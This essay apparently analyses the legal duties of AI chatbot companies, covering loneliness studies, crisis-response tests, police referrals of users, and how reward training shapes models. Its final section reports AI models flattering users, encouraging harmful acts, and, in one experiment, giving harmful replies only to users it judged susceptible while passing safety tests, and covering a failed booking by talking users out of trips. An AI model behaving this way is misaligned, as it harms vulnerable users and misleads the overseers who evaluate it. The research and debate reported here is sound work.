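Kuta and colleagues cite an experiment in which therapists tried to tell transcripts of human therapy from chatbot transcripts and were right 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The therapists who preferred the chatbots' answers in the blind comparison by Wang and colleagues were still reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information, often because they feared incorrect or harmful content.

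That comparison could not have tested their fear. Each therapist saw single replies to written questions, and the researchers had checked beforehand that none of the replies contained anything harmful. The comparison also left out much of a therapist's work, such as asking about what the person hasn't mentioned. If even professionals can't recognize a machine by how it writes, Mara can't judge its competence that way. This supports the rules against chatbots that claim to hold a license.

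### Loneliness and dependence

In the largest experiment on loneliness, conducted in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a second group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that the people who talked to chatbots enjoyed it. A company that only asked users to rate their conversations would have missed the harm.

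The harm may be small. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) planned to recruit enough people to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, which few individuals would notice. The experiment also assigned personal conversations to people who had not sought them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in its experiments that AI gave better support than a human stranger only when people had chosen it. Someone like Mara, who opens the chatbot because she wants to talk, may get more from it than a participant completing a daily task.

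In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after they got AI back, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state did not improve, however. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. If drafting emails with AI also makes people lonelier, because they no longer ask a colleague for help, duties that apply only to counseling would not address much of the effect.

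Smaller experiments mostly found that chatbots made little difference to loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student every day. It fell by about 2% both among those who talked to a supportive chatbot and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot did ease students' negative moods. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health.

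The topic of conversation may matter as well as the chatbot's manner. In the month-long experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot that sought a relationship with users had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. But people who discussed emotional issues ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics.

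Other trials had better results. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that Replika eased loneliness in a randomized study of 120 severely lonely students. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness also fell faster among users of the wellness app Flourish than in the comparison group. In earlier experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?*, one 15-minute talk with a friendly chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot might comfort people on the night they use it but still leave them lonelier after a month if they see friends less during that time. Very isolated people have less company to lose, so the balance of benefit and harm may be better for them.

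The evidence on dependence comes largely from people who chose how much to use a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no significant difference overall, but people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people and had slightly lower well-being. Neither result establishes that chatbot use caused the harm, since people who are losing touch with friends may turn to chatbots more. A year-long study in four countries suggests that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that this use then makes them lonelier (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning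 to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

Companion chatbots are not always habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the Replika trial, the word games had proved harder to give up than the chatbot. The review also describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, that kept people talking longer. The audit is the best evidence for a duty of loyalty. A regulator can read such messages and forbid them without proving that they made anyone lonelier.

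### How models answer people in crisis

In a study published in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each chatbot 100 times. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude answered the least risky questions and never directly answered the most dangerous ones, but none of the three chatbots reliably distinguished the levels in between. The study tested models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

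In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5 on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The model followed the company's rules in 91% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. In conversations that involved psychosis, mania or similar emergencies, the rate rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to grade replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These scores therefore measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, which many clinicians might have written differently.

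Anthropic's models also improved. In the long simulated conversations where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86%, its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had scored 56%.

Delusions are harder to test because the user may never write anything that sounds like an emergency. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations in which a user's beliefs grew steadily stranger over 12 messages, and tested eight models on them. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. On average, the models suggested help or tried to bring the user back to reality in only about a third of the replies that called for it, and they did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion.

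Companies have replaced all these models, so the scores are a poor guide to how their current chatbots behave. But the scores help plaintiffs in design cases. If one update raises a model's score on the company's own tests from 27% to 92%, the company can hardly argue that no safer design was possible. The scores also support a crisis protocol that regulators test in long conversations and with users who never mention suicide. None of these tests measured whether better answers kept anyone safer.

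### Delusions linked to chatbots

Journalists often write of "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite evidence against them. A friend would probably worry about someone who claims to have uncovered a secret message, but a sycophantic chatbot may agree and add details. It may also remain available all night, and lost sleep can itself bring on mania or psychosis.

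Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. Her doctors could read the conversations, which makes this one of the better-documented cases. But she also took a prescribed stimulant and had gone a long time without sleep, and either could have contributed. She became ill again months later, after another period of poor sleep and heavy chatbot use.

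In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. They also found patients who had used chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness or for company. The figure of 38 does not show how common the harm is. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, which would make the count too low, but a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT while delusional does not establish that ChatGPT made the delusion worse.

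OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people in October 2025, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a user base that large, some people would be psychotic or manic even if they had never used a chatbot. No one has established how many users would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

Even so, the evidence is good enough to support a product warning. It would be a small burden for companies to tell users that chatbots tend to agree with them, and that people with a history of psychosis or mania should take particular care. The evidence also supports training models not to endorse delusions. It gives much less support to bans on AI therapy, because several of the best-known cases involve general-purpose chatbots that would remain available under most of those bans.

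### Why the net effect is still unknown

Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep the people most likely to be harmed out of their trials. The Therabot team excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which would probably have ruled out Mara because of her antidepressant. The trials also last weeks, often with reminders to take part. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), about people with suicidal thoughts who confide in chatbots, notes that people use digital mental health tools much less in ordinary life than in trials. It adds that research on specialized therapy chatbots does not examine why people turn to general-purpose ones for support.

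Trials of this size also can't detect rare harms. As an invented example, suppose 15 in 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 18 would if they used one. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need almost 3 million people in each group. A chatbot could also prevent thousands of deaths a year across all its users, and no trial so far would have detected it.

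Lawsuits have the opposite weakness. They concern the gravest cases, but nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of a product's 800 million users would die by suicide every year even if the product had no effect on anyone. A few dozen suits can show that particular conversations were dangerous, but not whether the product raises or lowers that total. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, so the benefits don't appear in court records.

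Courts and legislatures can make some decisions without knowing whether confiding in chatbots does more good than harm overall. A chatbot that encourages suicide is dangerous no matter how many other users it comforts. The overall effect matters much more in deciding whether to ban AI therapy, because a ban removes the help along with the harm.

The most useful new study would recruit people who have had suicidal thoughts and are waiting for therapy. Researchers would randomly offer them a current general-purpose chatbot, a supervised therapy chatbot or the usual wait with regular check-ins, and clinicians would monitor everyone. Over a year, researchers would record who started therapy and count hospital stays and suicide attempts, which are far more common than deaths in this group. If 10% of those who waited attempted suicide and a chatbot cut that to 8%, about 3,200 people in each group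 would be enough to detect the difference. Such a result for the general-purpose chatbot would be very strong support for access. If it instead led to more attempts, or to the same number with fewer people starting therapy, that would favor keeping unsupervised chatbots out of counseling.

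## Can dangerous users be identified, and does reporting them prevent harm?

A duty to protect people like Daniel helps only if companies can tell real threats from the many messages that lead to no harm, and reporting a threat makes someone safer. Companies have published little evidence on either point, but research on therapists and their patients provides some.

### How many users show signs of danger

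In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. These are still the best-known figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI gave no estimate for users who threaten others and does not appear to have published newer figures for any of these groups.

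The suicide figure is plausible, since about 1.5% of American adults report in government surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year. But OpenAI counted these users with software that makes mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, a third of the 0.15% it flagged would be errors. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

The only official number on threats against others is a count of reports. OpenAI disclosed on October 30, 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The total is a little over two referrals a day, or roughly one for every four million of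 the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier.

OpenAI reports far more people for child sexual abuse material than for threats. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of such material for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Software can check an image against a list of known illegal images, but no such list exists for threats. In the same six months, governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI for users' data, up from 10 in the previous half-year.

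Anthropic does not appear to publish a count of its referrals to police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, identifies two within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for either referral.

### Why most flagged users are harmless

Even very accurate software is mostly wrong when it searches for something rare. The share of flags that are correct is

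(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of users who are dangerous, s the share of dangerous users whom the software catches, and f the share of harmless users whom it wrongly flags.

Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users plan an attack in a given year. The software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and clear 99% of the mistaken ones. These rates are invented.

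| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the software | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Reported after human review | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |

The company would report about 12 harmless people for every dangerous one, and it would still miss 190 people who were planning attacks.

Reviewing the flags would be affordable. At ten minutes each, a million flags would take 83 full-time workers about a year. But ten minutes is a short time to review a two-month conversation like Mara's. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* also describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

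If reviewers cleared 99.9% of the mistaken flags instead of 99%, the share of reports that are correct would rise sharply, to about 45%. That would be hard to achieve, because once the obvious novels and song lyrics are cleared, the remaining flags look like real threats, and a reviewer can't question the user. A company can also report only the clearest threats, as OpenAI's low count suggests it does. A larger share of its reports will then be correct, but it will miss more of the people who go on to attack someone.

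### What happens to people who are reported

A Florida case from 2026 closely resembles Mara's. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her and that she had saved many of his messages. Police therefore had evidence besides the chats. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges under an agreement that gave him eight years' probation and no felony conviction.

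Even this report may have come late. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, the man wrote in March that he would act by the end of the month. Federal agents gave his messages to the county sheriff in May.

In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June after OpenAI alerted the FBI to his messages to ChatGPT about killing his son. Police believed he meant to act within a day. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) quotes a police official as saying that everything the company reported proved true, while the man's lawyer says his client was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him without charge but with an electronic tag and a ban on contact with his son.

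His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation, Rijo reports. The files in the Florida case left out ChatGPT's replies too. Those replies could show whether the chatbot had encouraged a threat or been writing a story with the user. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts question using chats as evidence without their full context.

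One of Anthropic's known referrals concerned a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary and allegedly wrote in September that she would attack a sheriff's office (TechSpot, *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*, 2026). According to the arrest report, an automated system flagged what she wrote and a person then reviewed it, but Anthropic had not confirmed its role when *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) was published. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). If she was only venting, the referral put her at risk of prison for something she had told no other person.

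OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots and cites the Brazilian case as an example. The arrests show that police take the reports seriously, but they can't show what the men would have done otherwise.

Most of the 10,000 harmless people in the worked example would probably get a visit from the police. Such visits usually end without injury, but The Washington Post counted 178 people whom American police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help on their behalf. Nobody has a reliable national count of these visits, so the risk per visit is unknown.

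Officers may also take the person to a hospital. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there hospitalized people much more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients who happened to see different doctors. Among patients on whom doctors might disagree, hospitalization nearly doubled both the risk of dying by suicide or overdose and the risk of being charged with a violent crime in the next three months. The finding does not apply to people whom every doctor would admit, but a company that lowered its threshold for reporting would mostly add uncertain cases.

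Companies can also take milder steps than contacting the police. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and to pause the accounts of users who do so repeatedly, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A mistaken pause does much less damage than a mistaken police visit, so a company can justify a pause on weaker evidence. But neither ending a conversation nor pausing an account would warn Daniel that he was in danger.

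### How well anyone predicts suicide or violence

Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors, such as depression or earlier self-harm, predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Matthew Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of psychiatric patients sorted into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. Over about five years, 95% of the higher-risk patients did not die by suicide, and about half of the suicides were among the lower-risk patients.

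Statistical models are better at ranking people by risk. Bradley Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 of them and found that most did this well. But with most of the models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. Suicide is rare even among patients, so most of the flags were false alarms, as in the worked example.

Researchers have had more success predicting violence, partly because they study people who are often violent. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) analyzed risk assessment tools in 73 groups, mostly of offenders and psychiatric patients. Of the people rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, compared with 9% of the rest.

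Clinicians who rely on their own judgment do somewhat worse than such tools. Charles Lidz and colleagues (1993) studied psychiatric emergency patients and found that 53% of those who had worried the clinicians later became violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) estimated from earlier studies that, in every 1,000 predictions, statistical methods would correctly identify about 90 more violent clients than clinicians would.

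None of these tools was designed for chat logs, and reviewers at AI companies often lack the information the tools require, such as a criminal record. But the reviewers may have the person's own statement of what they intend to do, which most of the studies lacked. Lisa Warren and colleagues (2008) followed 613 people convicted of threatening to kill in Victoria, Australia. Within ten years, 44% had a conviction for further violence, and 3% had killed someone. These people had made threats serious enough to prosecute, so the rates for chatbot users are surely lower. Even so, a direct threat against a named person is a much better reason to act than a reviewer's impression that someone is dangerous.

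That favors Justice Mosk's position in *Tarasoff*, which limited the duty to danger that therapists had actually recognized. The research gives even less support to requiring companies to call the police about suicidal users in general. It is not an argument against offering those users help, because an unnecessary offer does little harm.

### Edwards's study of homicide

*Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, is the most direct test of whether a duty to warn saves lives. States imposed the duty on therapists at different times, and some never made it mandatory. Edwards compared how homicide rates changed in states that adopted a mandatory duty with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This comparison controls for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country. If homicides fell by 10% in states without the duty and by 5%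 in states that had just adopted it, Edwards would attribute the gap to the duty.

Edwards found that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. One proposed explanation, which Justice Clark raised in his *Tarasoff* dissent, is that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy. Another is that therapists who fear lawsuits avoid treating violent patients.

The effect is implausibly large. People with serious mental illness commit perhaps 5% to 10% of American homicides, and many of them are not in therapy at the time. If patients in therapy committed 5% of all homicides, the duty would have to double the number they commit to raise the total by 5%.

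The comparison between states is also open to doubt. Many of them adopted the duty in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade was raising homicide rates in some states far more than in others. The date of adoption isn't always clear, either. California's 1985 statute, for instance, narrowed a duty its courts had already created. Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) has since shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when places adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

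Therapists may not have known what their state required. Yvona Pabian and colleagues (2009) surveyed psychologists in four states and found that 76% misunderstood the law, many believing they had to warn someone when they did not. If therapists behaved much the same with or without the duty, a large effect on homicide is hard to explain.

Edwards's result is therefore weak evidence that mandatory duties cause killings, but no comparable study shows that the duties prevent them. It is even weaker evidence about chatbots, because losing a chatbot is unlikely to deprive a violent person of effective treatment. The possibility that users would hide their plans is more relevant.

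### Whether people stop confiding

People disclose less to someone who might act on what they say. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) found that soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in an anonymous survey as they did in the US Army's routine health screening after deployment. In an experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues (1997), 46.5% of teenagers who heard a doctor promise confidentiality were willing to discuss sensitive subjects, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality.

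Fear of being sent to a hospital is a common reason people hide suicidal thoughts. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapists, and 70% said they feared consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization. People with that fear are unlikely to welcome a chatbot that may call the police.

Nobody seems to have measured how reporting affects what people tell chatbots. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer threats to the police, and the Florida and Brazilian men wrote theirs months later. They may not have known about the policy, since few people read such announcements. Arrests get much more attention, so users could become more guarded as news of them spreads. Someone who really is planning violence can also download a model and run it on their own computer, where no company will see the messages.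 If the people most worth reporting leave first, a company will monitor mostly harmless users.

The effect on suicidal users matters more because there are so many of them. The US Army and therapy studies are a good reason to handle suicidal messages separately from reports about violence, and to tell users clearly that disclosing suicidal thoughts will not lead to a police visit. A company can honestly promise this only if its reviewers follow that rule, even when a message mentions both suicide and harm to someone else.

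### The incentive not to look

If a company owes a duty only once it knows of a threat, it can reduce its liability by knowing less. It could switch off its detection software, employ fewer reviewers or delete flags before anyone reads them. Lior expects that a duty to protect would lead companies to stop staff from reading conversations unless software flagged them. That would improve privacy, but companies would still decide how sensitive to make the software.

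Companies don't automatically look for every kind of danger. In ChatGPT's earlier years, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI may not have expected people to confide in ChatGPT so much. Even so, a legal duty that applied only to dangers a company knew about would have left OpenAI in a better legal position than a competitor that looked for distress and found it.

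This incentive doesn't always stop companies from looking. The duty to report child abuse material also begins only when a company finds it, yet OpenAI still looks for it. But possessing that material is a crime, and a company known for tolerating it would soon lose customers and business partners. A company takes less risk by ignoring a threat in a private chat, at least until the user attacks someone.

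### Possible remedies

A legislature could require companies to monitor conversations for threats. Companies would no longer benefit from not looking, but they would have to scan everyone's private messages, and the requirement would conflict with services that encrypt chats so that nobody else can read them. A monitoring mandate could also make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules as government searches. If a law made OpenAI search Mara's chats, her lawyer could argue that the search was unconstitutional and ask a court to exclude the results.

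A narrower rule would treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court set a strict test for deliberate ignorance, under which the defendant must believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that switched off its threat detection after a lawyer warned about liability might meet that test, but one that had never built any probably would not. Courts could hold more companies responsible by asking whether a reasonable company with that many users confiding in it would have had some way to detect threats.

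Companies may also fear that the person they report will sue, which is why some laws protect reports made in good faith. California protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police, and federal law gives companies broad protection for child abuse reports. But if the law protected only the decision to report, reporting would always be safer for the company, and many more harmless users would get police visits. It would be better to protect an honest decision about whether or not to report, if a trained reviewer made it promptly and recorded the reasons. In the Jane Doe suit, OpenAI would then have to produce the reasons an employee restored the account of the man she accuses.

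A legislature will need better data to judge whether the rule it chooses works. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing specific figures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how many chats it ends or how many accounts it bans or pauses. The most useful data would be how many flags people reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what the police found after each referral. A regulator could also tell the police in advance, have testers write staged threats, and count how many reached a reviewer in time. It could then estimate how many real threats the company misses, which it cannot do from a count of referrals.

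## How each duty would change the training of models

A legal duty changes a chatbot mainly by changing what its developer scores during training. Training makes high-scoring replies more common and low-scoring ones rarer, so when a court or legislature tells a company what its chatbot must not do, engineers have to turn that duty into something a computer can score.

### How approval becomes behavior

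Before approval-based training, the developer usually trains the model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The developer adjusts this model until its scores predict the choices as well as possible under the formula

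P(raters prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one scores a full point higher, it predicts that about 73% of raters will choose it.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to many messages, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a chatbot trained only to raise its score can end up writing strange text that scores well but that people don't like.

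This step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose 57% of raters prefer an agreeable answer to a challenging one, a gap of about 0.3 in the scores. If the chatbot starts out giving each answer half the time, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeable one by e^(0.3/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 20 to 1, so the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 95% of the time.

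Raters also judge an answer right after reading it. If Mara stops taking her antidepressant and relapses weeks later, the reward model's training data won't include the relapse.

### Adding welfare to the score

Suppose the chatbot has two possible replies when Mara asks whether to stop her antidepressant. The agreeable one tells her that she knows herself best and should trust her instincts. The challenging one asks why she wants to stop, explains that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and urges her to talk to her prescriber first. In this invented example, the agreeable reply scores 0.8 for approval and −0.4 for its effect on her welfare. The challenging one scores 0.5 and 0.3. The developer combines the two scores using a weight, w:

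score = (1 − w) × approval + w × welfare

| Weight on welfare (w) | Agreeable reply | Challenging reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The challenging reply scores higher only when w exceeds 0.3, which is the approval gap divided by the sum of the two gaps, 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7).

Milder flattery is much harder to remove. Suppose the chatbot tells Mara that her friends don't understand her. Compared with a more honest reply, this one again scores 0.3 higher on approval, but only 0.1 lower on welfare. The honest reply then scores higher overall only if w exceeds 0.75. A developer who set w at 0.5 would correct the medical advice but not the flattery, even though two months of flattery might harm Mara more than one bad answer.

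The developer could instead set a floor, discarding any reply with a welfare score below, say, −0.2 and choosing the most popular of the rest. This would also stop the bad medical advice but allow the flattery. Negligence law works somewhat like a floor, because it punishes serious injuries and ignores most small ones. A duty of loyalty is closer to requiring a higher w.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally tipped this balance toward approval with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on April 25 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

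The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects worse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

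OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reactions. Measuring users' approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release, even when users' ratings were good.

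OpenAI's account describes a mistake, while several states' suits allege a deliberate attempt to build dependence. A plaintiff suing for negligence could accept that account and still argue that a careful company would have listened to its testers.

### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, these users said they wanted to do something harmful and approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the models were encouraging drug use, theft and violence. The methamphetamine example that Illinois's regulators cited came from this experiment.

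The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to identify those users from information about them and gave harmful replies only to them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard sycophancy tests found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. A regulator who looked only at average behavior would have approved the chatbot.

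Neither of two obvious remedies fully solved the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model veto bad replies before training often helped but sometimes caused subtler problems. In a ticket-booking test, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about a failed booking, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead. Williams and colleagues used simulated people and models that are now old, so their results don't show how often this happens in real products. The results are still a good reason to test chatbots separately on vulnerable users.

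### Why people reward flattery

Real people also prefer flattery that worsens their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

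The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a critical one. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Flattery distorted judgment about equally in both groups, so telling Mara that she is talking to software would probably not protect her from it.

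The experiments measured people's intentions, not their actions. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

A study of a newer model suggests that companies gain little by adding more flattery but lose something by removing it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly challenged them. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve their emails.

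| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | Higher |
| Told to agree strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

A company that made its chatbot more honest could therefore lose users to competitors that did not. This is a good argument for a legal duty, since a rule binding every company would remove much of that disadvantage. However, Naveed and Fain found that the version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. Flattery may do less harm in a debate about plastic bags, though, than in a quarrel with a partner.

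### Whether newer models flatter less

Sycophancy has not fallen steadily as models have improved. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The increase was small overall but concentrated in certain models and kinds of question.

Some older tests no longer distinguish between models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used simple tests, such as whether a model retracts an answer when a user objects, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. GPT-5.4-mini's trouble under repeated pressure suggests that sycophancy now occurs mainly in longer conversations, which simple tests do not cover.

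Anthropic's results from December 2025 varied widely with the test. In simulated conversations of dozens of messages, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model. The company also had the models take over real conversations in which older versions of Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, since Anthropic had not picked out the sycophantic ones. But if Mara sent another message after two months of agreement, the model's situation would be closer to this test than to a new conversation.

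Anthropic attributes the difference between the two models to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to challenge people more, found that users sometimes felt it went too far, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. The decision was reasonable, but the company was again using people's reactions to decide how honest its model should be with them.

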